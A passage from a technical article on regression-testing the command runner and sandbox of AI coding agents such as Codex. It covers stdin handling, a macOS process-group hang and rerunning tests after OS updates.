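| Operating-system update | The whole table and 300 forced timeouts |
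| Change to the runner or sandbox rules | The whole table for every launch method, then the replay |

Old faults can return when developers rewrite code. Codex gives its commands no standard input, because some would otherwise wait for it forever. When OpenAI rewrote Codex in Rust, its developers forgot to do this and had to add it again. The row with a program that reads a line of input would have caught the omission.

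A change that works on one system can also fail on another. Traut's *Avoid setpgid for inherited stdio on macOS (#8691)* describes commands that hung in Codex's macOS sandbox because Codex had moved them into a new process group while they were still attached to the terminal. Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* is suitably strict about the early Windows version of Anthropic's sandbox tool, requiring an application to have its own regression tests before claiming to support the tool on Windows.

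Developers can easily miss automatic overnight updates. The runner can store the version numbers from its last complete test and compare them with the current ones each time it starts. If any have changed, it can rerun the tests in the table, which takes a couple of minutes, and block project code until every test passes.
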